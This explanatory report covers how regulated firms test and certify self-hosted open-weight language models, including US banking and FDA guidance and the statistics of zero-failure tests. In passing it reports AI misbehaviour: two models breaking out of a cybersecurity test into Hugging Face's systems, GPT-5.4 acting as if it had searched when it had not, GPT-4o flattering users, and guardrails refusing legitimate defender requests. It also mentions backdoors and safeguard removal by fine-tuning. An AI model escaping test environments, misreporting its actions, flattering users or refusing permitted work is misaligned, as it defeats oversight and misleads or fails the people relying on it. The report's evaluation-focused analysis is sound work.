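# Safety evaluation and certification of open-weight AI models for regulated enterprise use

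## What is an open-weight model, and why do regulated firms want one?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A company can run it on its own machines and change it without asking the organisation that trained it. Banks, hospitals and public bodies find this attractive, largely because their data can stay in-house. They must also show their regulators that whatever they deploy is safe for its purpose. With an open-weight model, much of the work of showing this moves from the developer to them. There is little agreement yet on how much testing is enough, or on what a safety certificate for such a model should cover.

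A language model is essentially a long calculation. It turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through dozens of layers, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The parameters, or weights, are the constants in that calculation. Training adjusts them over trillions of tokens of text, after which they are stored in an ordinary file. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two models. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of about 61 gibibytes, which fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor (GPU), and the smaller runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that the largest open models have nearly 3 trillion parameters, which would fill about twenty of those GPUs at the same compression.

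Open-weight is a weaker condition than open-source. The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open-source software, and its definition for AI also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included this account. Full openness is rare, though a Swiss public consortium has published the weights, data and training code of a national model. So a bank that has a model's weights usually still cannot find out what the model learned from, or whether its training data included the questions in a published test. Licences also vary, and Gillin notes that some restrict commercial use.

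### One request, two routes

Suppose a hospital clerk asks an AI assistant to summarise a discharge letter. With a hosted model, the hospital's software sends the letter to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API). A classifier may screen the text before it reaches the model. The model then answers, or refuses if it learned to do so in post-training (the later training that shapes how it answers and what it refuses). A second classifier may screen the answer before it is sent back. The developer also knows who holds the account, watches traffic for signs of misuse, and can cut off customers who break its terms. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe some combination of these measures as the usual way developers of the most capable closed models reduce risk.

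With a self-hosted model, the hospital sends the letter to a server it owns or rents, and the model there returns a summary. This setup lacks most of the outer layers.

| Safeguard | Hosted by the developer | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the weights | Present | Present, until someone alters the weights |
| Screening of requests and answers | The developer runs it | Absent unless the deployer installs its own |
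| Checks on who the user is | The developer checks the account holder | Whatever log-in system the deployer has |
| Monitoring for misuse | The developer watches traffic | Only the deployer can see the traffic |
| Repair of a fault | The developer patches or withdraws the model | The deployer has to find a fix and install it |

When OpenAI released its gpt-oss weights, it warned that enterprises would in some contexts have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its API. It also published a "model card" instead of its usual "system card", explaining that other people would build and maintain the systems that use the models.

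Sometimes firms want an open-weight model because it runs without a hosted provider's guardrails. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts most of the world's shared models. *Banks Bet on Open AI After OpenAI's Own Hack* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigators first sent the exploit code to hosted models for analysis, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team completed the analysis on its own hardware with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. A bank's fraud or security team could easily have its requests blocked for the same reason. A self-hosted model would avoid that problem, but it would also answer a malicious employee's requests just as readily.

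### Who does what

The developer trains the model, an integrator builds a product on it, and the deployer uses the product. For example, Z.ai might train a model, a software company might sell a claims-handling tool built on it, and an insurer might use that tool. A bank that downloads weights and builds its own assistant is both integrator and deployer. This is common with open models, and it leaves the bank with nobody to pass questions to.

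Regulators, financial firms and AI vendors disagree about who should be responsible. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed all three groups for the University of Cambridge, with partners including the Bank for International Settlements and the International Monetary Fund. In the survey, 38% of regulators put primary responsibility on the regulated institution, compared with 18% of financial firms and 16% of vendors. Most of the remaining firms and vendors did not settle on any single alternative, and the most common answer in both groups was "case by case".

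Four terms for checking a model also differ in meaning. An evaluation is a set of tests that records how a model or system behaves. In an audit, someone outside the responsible team checks the evidence and procedures against stated criteria. Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, system or organisation meets a stated standard. In a conformity assessment, a provider shows that a product meets legal requirements, either through its own assessment or through an outside body. A model can therefore undergo many evaluations without being certified, and a certificate for a company's management procedures does not show that anyone has tested the model it runs.

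### Why regulated firms choose open weights

The first reason is privacy, which 74% of financial firms and 80% of regulators in the Cambridge survey named, together with data protection, among the top risks of AI, more than named any other risk. Traditional institutions rely more on their own premises or a local cloud (39%) than financial technology start-ups do (23%), so many already have somewhere to run a model. Hardware demands are also falling. *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes new models from Thinking Machines, PrismML and Sarvam that run on laptops or single chips. Some organisations also face legal limits on where they can run a model, and Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical workloads.

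Hosted services address this concern with security audit reports, terms that fit US health-privacy law, and a promise to retain no data, all of which Mozilla lists as standard for closed models. A self-hosting firm relies on physical control of the servers instead of that promise, and must secure them itself. That may explain why "security, privacy, or compliance concerns" is also the second most common difficulty that developers report with open models, at 26%.

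The cost argument for open-weight models is stronger when another company hosts them than when a firm runs them on its own hardware. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers traffic through its gateway, a service that passes requests from applications to many different models. In June 2026, open-weight models handled 29% of the tokens for under 4% of the spending, so the average closed-model token cost about ten times as much, or more. Those prices are for hosted models. A firm that buys its own processors pays for them even when they are idle, and in VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81% of enterprises with AI in production said that the GPUs they use sit idle at least half the time.

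The published evidence for hospitals is thinner. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3, then one of its strongest closed models, on HealthBench, a test built from realistic health conversations. The company suggested that open models could matter most in global health, where privacy and cost are both constraints, but warned in the same document that the models are not for diagnosis or treatment. A self-hosted model may be the only practical option for some public bodies, since 46% of the financial regulators in the Cambridge survey use no cloud infrastructure.

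It is hard to tell how many regulated firms have adopted open-weight models. The soundest source for finance is the Cambridge Judge Business School survey described in *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*, which covered 628 organisations, including 203 fintechs, 149 established institutions and 130 regulators. Of the financial firms surveyed, 76% used OpenAI, 57% Google, 35% Anthropic and 15% DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of widely used open-weight models. The DeepSeek figure is only a rough proxy for open-weight use, since a firm can use DeepSeek's hosted service and other developers publish weights too.

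Traffic counts show a much larger shift. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports figures from the data company Databricks, in which open-weight models' share of enterprise tokens rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November. The data come from more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). Gillin reports that the share on Vercel's gateway rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. But both companies sell the service they are measuring, and token counts give most weight to a few heavy users. *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (Constellation Research, 2026) notes that when open models carried 29% of Vercel's tokens in June, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers had one in production. Gateway counts also miss a bank that runs everything on its own premises, which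 is the case of most interest here.

Surveys suggest that more people try open models than use them in production. Mozilla found that 79% of developers who add AI to applications use open models, but only 51% of those users have them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. The production rate for closed models rises from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while the rate for open models rises only from 53% to 57%, according to SlashData, which ran the survey with Mozilla. In August, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) described open weights as "far from the norm" in enterprises but more popular in highly regulated industries. They seem to be a fast-growing minority choice for production use in those industries. Some firms may be using them without knowing it. When VentureBeat asked enterprises which of their models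 were open-weight, 27% of those that answered either did not know or could not say with confidence.

Firms that choose an open-weight model give up less capability than they used to. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a public closed model first reached each leading open model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind, which is the relevant figure for a firm whose rules exclude Chinese models. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months. The gap varies by task. In September Mozilla found it was widest in expert-graded professional work, where the closed model Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points. On the usual chess scale, graders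 would prefer Claude Fable 5's work about 63 times in 100.

### What changes for risk management

Casper and colleagues note that open weights are hard to manage partly because anyone who holds them can switch off safeguards that sit outside the model, such as input and output filters. A developer can publish a good filter alongside its model but cannot make anyone use it. Inside a bank, keeping the filter in place therefore becomes an organisational question of who has permission to remove it and who would notice if it were removed.

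Anyone who has the weights can also alter them. Firms often want open models so that they can adapt them to their own documents and vocabulary through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken the refusals that the developer trained into the model.

Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month (Casper et al.), OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made users switch to it. Developers cannot monitor their open-weight models centrally either, so they may never learn how a model fails in, for example,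 a hospital they did not know was using it.

The supply chain is another concern. One group trains a model, another fine-tunes it, a third compresses it to run on cheaper hardware, and someone re-uploads the result, often from a different country. Any of them could introduce a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour), and when harm follows, it is hard to establish who is responsible. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, by Gillin's count, so a deployer has to know which copy it took and from whom.

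The same openness helps a firm that has to produce evidence. Anyone can test the model without the developer's permission, for as long as they have working hardware. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier. A hospital can run thousands of its own past cases through a candidate model without sending any records outside, and a specialist can examine the model's internal activations, which an API normally hides. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists auditability among the reasons for adoption, though being able to inspect a model's billions of weights doesn't mean understanding them.

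An open-weight model also stays the same until the firm that downloaded it changes or replaces it. Hosted services often let customers stay on a dated version, but the provider decides when to retire it. With a downloaded model, last year's test results still apply as long as the rest of the configuration (the system prompt, tools, numerical precision and so on) is also unchanged. The drawback is that any faults remain until the firm corrects them.

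### Two different risks

Open models carry two kinds of risk that call for different evidence, though debates often conflate them. Deployment risk is harm from the firm's own use, such as an assistant leaving an allergy out of a discharge letter or a lending tool treating some applicants unfairly. Third-party misuse is harm by strangers who download the same weights. Casper and colleagues focus mostly on misuse. They note that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

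A bank's decision to adopt a model barely affects the second risk, because the weights are already public. The developer can affect that risk before release. The bank has much control over the first risk and will have to account for it.

The two risks sometimes overlap. A copy that someone altered for misuse can end up in a firm's supply chain, and a public-facing chatbot gives outsiders a way to misuse the firm's own deployment. But evidence about one risk is a poor guide to the other. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and in hacking, and its safety advisers concluded that even these did not reach the company's "High" capability threshold. That is useful evidence about what outsiders might do with the weights, but a hospital needs a different test to find out whether the model will leave a patient's allergy out of a discharge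 letter.

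## What must a bank or a hospital be able to show before it uses a model?

Neither the main supervisor of US national banks nor the US medical device regulator has set binding requirements specific to generative AI. In 2026 the bank supervisor published a guide for its examiners, and the device regulator published a discussion paper. These documents are still good indications of what a bank or hospital will have to answer for. Much of their content concerns how an organisation uses a model, which a developer that has only released the weights knows very little about.

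### Model risk guidance for banks

For fifteen years US banks worked from guidance issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. It defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs, so banks had to consider sound models used for the wrong job as well as faulty ones.

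The main remedy was independent validation, in which people who had not developed the model and had no stake in its approval examined it and kept checking it in use. With a credit-scoring model, a validator could ask why each variable was in the formula, check the data, and later compare predicted defaults with actual ones. Under the guidance, validators were also expected to provide "effective challenge", which meant knowing enough to find faults and having enough standing to get them fixed.

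Language models make all of this harder. Nobody can justify billions of parameters one at a time, developers rarely account for their training data, and a bank can't check a summary of a customer's complaint against a later outcome.

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC announced the change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Federal Reserve's version is SR 26-2. The agencies left generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as producing text) out of the new guidance because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving".

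The guidance still calls for validation of the models that remain in scope. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* reports that the rigour of validation should match the model's complexity and importance, and that validation should normally come before first use. This also applies to models bought from vendors, and banks should document any customisation. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism.

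A model covered by the guidance can take input from a model outside it. Suppose a bank uses an open-weight language model to read loan applicants' letters and passes the result to a conventional credit-scoring model, which the guidance covers. Whoever validates the credit-scoring model presumably needs to know how often the language model misreads a letter, even though the guidance does not cover the language model.

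American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepted that the old framework suited language models poorly but objected that the agencies had put nothing in its place. It predicted that examiners would still ask how a bank tests generative AI and who challenges the results, because banks must operate safely and soundly regardless. It also noted that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had found that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although it was labeled guidance. The April text is more explicit about being non-binding, but a bank would be unwise to treat the exclusion as permission to skip testing.

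The exclusion leaves self-hosting banks with less official guidance than banks that rent a model from a vendor. Tyche Consulting, which advises financial firms, says that models a bank builds or tunes belong under its model risk framework, and that models it uses through a vendor belong under the agencies' 2023 guidance on third parties. By that division, an open-weight model that a bank has fine-tuned counts as the bank's own. But the April guidance on a bank's own models excludes generative AI, while the 2023 guidance still applies to a bank that rents the same model from a vendor.

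In April the agencies also said they planned a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

### What OCC examiners may ask

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), a framework for examiners reviewing a bank's use of AI. The title is misleading because the OCC, following an executive order, now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Even an ordinary customer-service chatbot falls under the term. The OCC says the framework applies more to generative and agentic AI than to other models, which the April guidance still covers.

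The OCC's framework for examiners sets no expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks do not have to assess themselves against it. The framework comes only from the OCC, and many state-chartered banks are supervised by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC instead. But *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats it as a guide to what examiners may consider, including testing, vendor management and human oversight, so banks have reason to prepare for questions on those topics.

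The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. A bank may classify each use by the consequences of failure, how much authority it gives the system, and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. Morrison Foerster lists further factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are, and where the system came from.

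The same weights can belong in different tiers depending on how they are used. A bank might use one open-weight model both to draft internal memos and to freeze accounts on suspicion of fraud. A bad memo wastes some of an employee's time, but a wrongly frozen account can leave a customer unable to pay the rent. The second use needs much stronger evidence, but a developer's test results for the weights would be the same for both.

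The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how much the use matters. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may also adapt its validation to how fast the system changes, how much it relies on outside suppliers, and its non-determinism, meaning the same input can produce different outputs. A single correct answer to a test question is therefore weak evidence, because the model might fail the same question on the next run.

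Examiners may also look at whether a bank monitors rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. A system that handles 99.9% of payments correctly still gets a thousand wrong in every million, and the damage depends on which payments those are. The framework has no prescriptive requirements, so the bank has to choose an acceptable failure rate and defend it.

**Third parties.** The OCC places vendor risk, testing, documentation and internal audit under "assurance", which means evidence that controls continue to work. For a hosted model, the provider has to supply much of that evidence. A bank that runs downloaded weights controls the servers and can gather more of the evidence directly, but it has to establish the file's provenance itself. The bank can record a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and attach every test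 result to that hash. Customers of a hosted model cannot do this because they never hold the file.

**Documentation.** Before deployment, and again after a material change, a bank may record:

- what the system is for and what it is not for
- who or what may invoke it
- which data and systems it can reach, and which actions it can take
- when a person must review its work or suspend it.

The inventory may link these limits to an owner and to the model's provenance. For more consequential or autonomous uses, the bank may document and test how it would detect a failure, switch the system off and carry on without it. One advantage of self-hosting is that a bank that keeps the previous weights can go back to them without asking a provider.

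All of this has little value if the human review is nominal. The framework distinguishes a person who approves each output before use from a person who monitors the system and can intervene. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the second arrangement requires the "practical ability to intervene", which one employee probably lacks when watching an agent that makes hundreds of decisions a minute.

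### What the FDA is considering for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, but not generative AI as such. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to the FDA's web page, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not communicate what evidence the agency will expect. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, reports in *GenAI* that the paper received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice.

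Many hospital uses of AI may fall outside the FDA's remit. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not settle which functions count as devices. A tool that only summarizes a discharge letter for a clerk may not be a device, but one that also recommends a change of dose could well be. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) advises makers of documentation tools that generate clinical content to recheck whether those tools are exempt. If a tool is not a device, the hospital has to decide what evidence to demand, and the FDA's questions are still useful for that.

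There is little precedent. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the medical software company Innolitics, names one, UpDoc's, that the FDA cleared in December 2025. By its account, a language model handles the conversation in UpDoc's product while a fixed protocol makes the decisions, which is very different from letting a language model make clinical decisions freely.

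Crowell's paper classifies software functions by how independently the software acts and how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. It describes four levels of independence: offering information, directing the user to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank lower in risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision, because an error in the stroke case could do much more harm. An instruction would still count as an instruction if the software added "talk to your doctor." The FDA also worries about long conversations that begin with general information and drift into advice.

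According to the paper, as quoted by Innolitics, the FDA would evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed". The law firm WSGR says this means that benchmark results for a foundation model (a general model that others build on) are unlikely to establish that a device built on it is competent. Prompts, retrieved documents, guardrails and the user interface can all change how the device performs. For example, a system prompt that limits summaries to a hundred words might lead the model to leave out the patient's allergy, and a benchmark of the weights alone would not reveal this.

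**Benchmarking.** The paper compares its approach to how medicine assesses doctors, by examination and then supervised practice. Benchmarking is the examination stage, which tests the configured device on large sets of cases outside the clinic. Innolitics set out ten elements, and a manufacturer would choose among them according to the device's use and risk.

Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within scope under adversarial prompting, and admitting uncertainty. Four cover clinical knowledge, gathering information, calculation (such as adjusting a dose for kidney function) and communication. Two test whether performance holds up across repeated runs and rephrased questions, and across patients with different dialects or literacy levels. The last applies only to agents.

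Refusing too often is also a safety failure. General-purpose models often learn to refuse questions about dangerous doses, which staff on a toxicology ward need answered. A refusal rate that looks reassuring in a developer's report could therefore be a defect in a hospital.

The FDA is also wary of public benchmarks because a model's training data may include the questions, scores may bunch near the top, and the cases may not resemble real patients. The hospital's own unpublished cases are a better test. Whoever grades the answers should be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer, and the FDA would apply that to an AI grader too.

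**Clinical confirmation.** Good benchmark scores do not guarantee that a tool works on a busy ward, so the FDA is considering a second stage with real or realistic use. It describes five approaches, in order of increasing rigour:

1. Run the device on records of past patients.
2. Run it alongside normal care and hide its outputs from staff ("shadow deployment").
3. Have trained actors play patients.
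4. Have clinicians judge its work on real cases.
5. Conduct a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

For the discharge-letter tool, a hospital might begin with the first two by running several thousand old letters through the model to check whether the summaries include every allergy, then running the tool in the background for a month while clerks work as usual. Neither step would show whether staff stop reading the original letter once they have a summary. WSGR notes that for some uses the FDA suggests assessing the clinician and the AI together, which would test for this problem.

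The hardest part may be deciding what counts as a pass. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the testing methods as reasonable and essentially familiar, but notes that sample sizes are unsettled and that the paper does not explain how to write the design requirements that pass criteria should be based on. A hospital can measure how often a tool omits an allergy without knowing what rate it should accept. Comparing the tool with clerks or doctors doing the same job would help, and the FDA has suggested a panel of clinicians or a median clinician as possible benchmarks.

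After release, a manufacturer might monitor the model by repeating the benchmarks on a schedule, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for drift, a gradual fall in performance as patients, data or components change. Freezing the weights prevents only some drift. For example, if the hospital adopts a new letter template, the same model may start missing things it used to catch.

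The FDA asks whether strong monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before release. Innolitics, which would benefit commercially, argues strongly that it could, because a study before launch measures one version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. But some of those failures will already have reached patients. Lenz adds that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them, and that the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers.

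The trade looks riskier for a self-hosted open model unless the hospital monitors it well, because even the manufacturer sees the device in use only if the hospital shares its logs. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has asked how to divide monitoring duties among manufacturers, clinicians and health care institutions. A small hospital may have no one to do the monitoring, and a manufacturer that relied on such a hospital for safety evidence would be taking a considerable risk.

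**Changes to the model.** A device can change when its manufacturer updates it or when the developer of the underlying model updates that model. The FDA is considering a range of responses, from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to a new authorisation. One option is a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes expected changes so that it can make them later without a new submission. A plan might cover quarterly retraining on new letters, with the same tests and thresholds each time. Replacing the underlying model with another developer's would probably be too large a change for such a plan.

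Covington also reports that the FDA wants ideas for detecting when outside developers update their models, such as contract terms and technical controls. Using downloaded weights largely avoids that problem, but the manufacturer or hospital then has to keep checking for corrected versions, because the developer has no list of users to notify.

### Who can supply the evidence

The banking and health documents both call for evidence that is specific to the model's use, proportionate to the consequences of error, and collected both before and after deployment. A hospital that buys a finished device can expect the manufacturer to provide much of this evidence, but a hospital or bank that builds its own tool from open weights is responsible for the integrator's share as well as its own.

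Of the evidence a bank or hospital needs, documents from the model's supplier are the hardest for it to produce itself. An FDA advisory committee wanted information on the data used to train and tune a third-party model, but recognised that device makers might struggle to get it. The committee thought monitoring was especially important when they could not. The FDA has suggested a voluntary scheme for developers to file such information confidentially. Without something similar, a firm using open weights usually has only the model card and licence, and no contract entitling it to more.

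The last column of the table is an inference from how self-hosting works, not a regulator's assessment.

| Evidence | What it has to show | Who can supply it | Effect of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Permitted tasks, users, data and actions, and when a person must step in | The integrator for its product, but only the deployer for its own workflow; the developer can state general limits | Little difference, though the developer cannot enforce its limits |
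| Validation on local data | Results on the organisation's own cases, in the configuration it will use | Only the deployer, or an integrator with access to its data | Easier: records stay in-house and testing needs no permission |
| Failure rates | How often serious errors occur, including rare ones | The developer for the released weights, the integrator for its product, and only the deployer for the live configuration | Easier to measure; harder to take from the developer once anyone has changed the model |
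| Change control | A record of each change and the tests that followed it | The developer for new versions; the integrator and deployer for their own changes | Easier to freeze a version; harder to learn of faults found elsewhere |
| Monitoring | Performance in use, incidents and drift | Only the deployer, unless it shares its logs with the integrator | Easier to keep full logs; harder overall, because no provider is watching as well |
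| Supplier documents | Training data, known weaknesses, security and commitments on updates | Only the developer for the model; the integrator for its product | Harder: there is usually no contract, though the deployer can inspect the weights |

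## How much testing does a safety claim need?

A hospital can run its discharge-letter tool on past letters and count how often a summary leaves out an allergy. What it can conclude from the count depends on more than the number of letters. Evaluation depth means how strong a safety claim a set of tests supports, and it has five parts:

- sample size: how many tests the evaluators ran
- coverage: how much of the tool's real use the tests represent
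- adversarial effort: how hard someone tried to make the tool fail, and with what access
- independence: whether the testers had a stake in the result
- match to the deployed configuration: whether the evaluators tested the same weights, prompts, settings and guard models (separate classifiers that check inputs or outputs) that staff will use.

In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) use similar criteria to judge which tests EU regulators may reasonably demand of developers. They add that a test should be sensitive enough to detect differences between models. Even a large test gives little information if every model passes it.

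### What a clean test proves

Suppose the tool fails on a share p of letters. It handles one randomly chosen letter correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent letters with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run of n letters would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

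| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures that limit allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A bank's assistant that answers a million questions a month could pass 30,000 tests without a failure and still fail 100 times a month. Its true failure rate may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that.

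Certificates should state whether their upper limit is one-sided or two-sided. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard exact method for counts of successes and failures. Its two-sided form splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit, which raises the upper limit to about 3.7/n.

A single failure raises the one-sided limit to about 4.7/n, so a firm that allows for one failure needs roughly 4,700 tests to claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. It may well need that allowance, because even a tool with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000 will fail at least once in 3,000 tests about 63% of the time. A tool has to be much better than the claim it supports to pass a zero-failure test reliably.

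That puts pressure on whoever runs the test, which is one reason independence matters. A tool that fails on one letter in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. If its maker responds to each failed test with a fix that does nothing and tries again on 3,000 new letters, the chance of passing within fourteen attempts is more than half. A report that mentions only the last attempt would make the tool look excellent. An outside tester can prevent this by setting the number of tests and the permitted failures in advance, and by publishing every attempt.

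### Why the real limit is usually worse

The 3/n limit assumes that the tests are independent, that the grader detects every failure, and that the test cases come from the same mix as real use. Tests of language models often violate all three.

Test sets often contain similar prompts, which provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. An evaluator might write 300 discharge letters and have a script produce ten variants of each, with different names, ages and drugs. That makes 3,000 tests, but a tool that handles one variant correctly will probably handle the other nine too. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always pass or fail together). With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the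 design effect is 5.5, so the 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 545 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 180. With ρ = 0.1, it would be about 1 in 530.

This correction is rough, because the formula was developed for averages, not rare events. The evaluator also cannot estimate ρ from a test without failures, because every result is the same. The evaluator has to use a value from earlier tests that did find failures or, more cautiously, count only the 300 original letters, which supports a claim of 1 in 100.

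Reworded variants of each test case are still worth running. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that innocent rewordings of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A test with one wording per case could easily miss this.

Grading errors can also weaken a safety claim. Reading 30,000 answers at two minutes each takes 1,000 hours, so evaluators usually have another language model do the grading. If this judge catches only a share s of real failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 3/(s × n). With a judge that catches 60%, a claim of 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 600. To measure s, evaluators have to collect known failures and count how many the judge catches. Even if it catches 50 out of 50, its miss rate could be as high as 6% by the rule of three, and it may do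 worse on kinds of failure that nobody collected. People also have to read the judge's false alarms, about 30 in 3,000 tests if it wrongly flags 1% of good answers.

The choice of grader can change a study's conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports 140 comparisons of how open models responded to the same harmful requests in different framings. The difference was significant in 21 comparisons when a language model judged the responses, but in only one when a keyword check was used.

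The effects of these problems multiply. With ten variants per letter, ρ = 0.5 and a judge that catches 60% of failures, 3,000 tests with no detected failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 1 in 110. That limit allows about 9,200 failures in a million uses, compared with 1,000 if the tests were independent and the judge caught every failure.

No formula corrects for test cases that differ from real use. Suppose a tenth of the hospital's letters are scans of handwritten notes and the test included only typed ones. The tool could fail on 5% of the scans, or 1 in 200 of all letters, and still make no errors on the test.

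OpenAI has published unusually direct evidence on how well tests predict real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write it instead. They then compared how often the new replies contained misbehaviour with how often it occurred after release. Where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, this method predicted the direction correctly in 92% of comparable cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better overall at predicting exact rates than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

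The largest prediction error came from a mismatch in configuration. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of this per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the test and live environments, and estimated that with a perfect match the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging for a firm that hosts its own model, because it can replay its past cases through the exact system it will use. But the study excluded enterprise customers and conversations with attached files, so it is weaker evidence about a bank's document tool.

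Changing even one setting can affect the results. Nazeri and colleagues repeatedly gave the same model the same prompt at two temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is) and saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. An evaluation therefore has to record such settings. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested that open model in two configurations, on the developer's service with its filter active and on a third party's machines without it. A firm that hosts the model itself without a filter should look at the second set of results.

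### Averages and persistent attackers

An average failure rate can badly understate the risk from someone who is trying to cause the failure and can keep retrying. If each attempt at a forbidden request succeeds 1% of the time, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At a rate of 1 in 1,000, reaching about the same odds takes 1,000 attempts, which a script can easily make.

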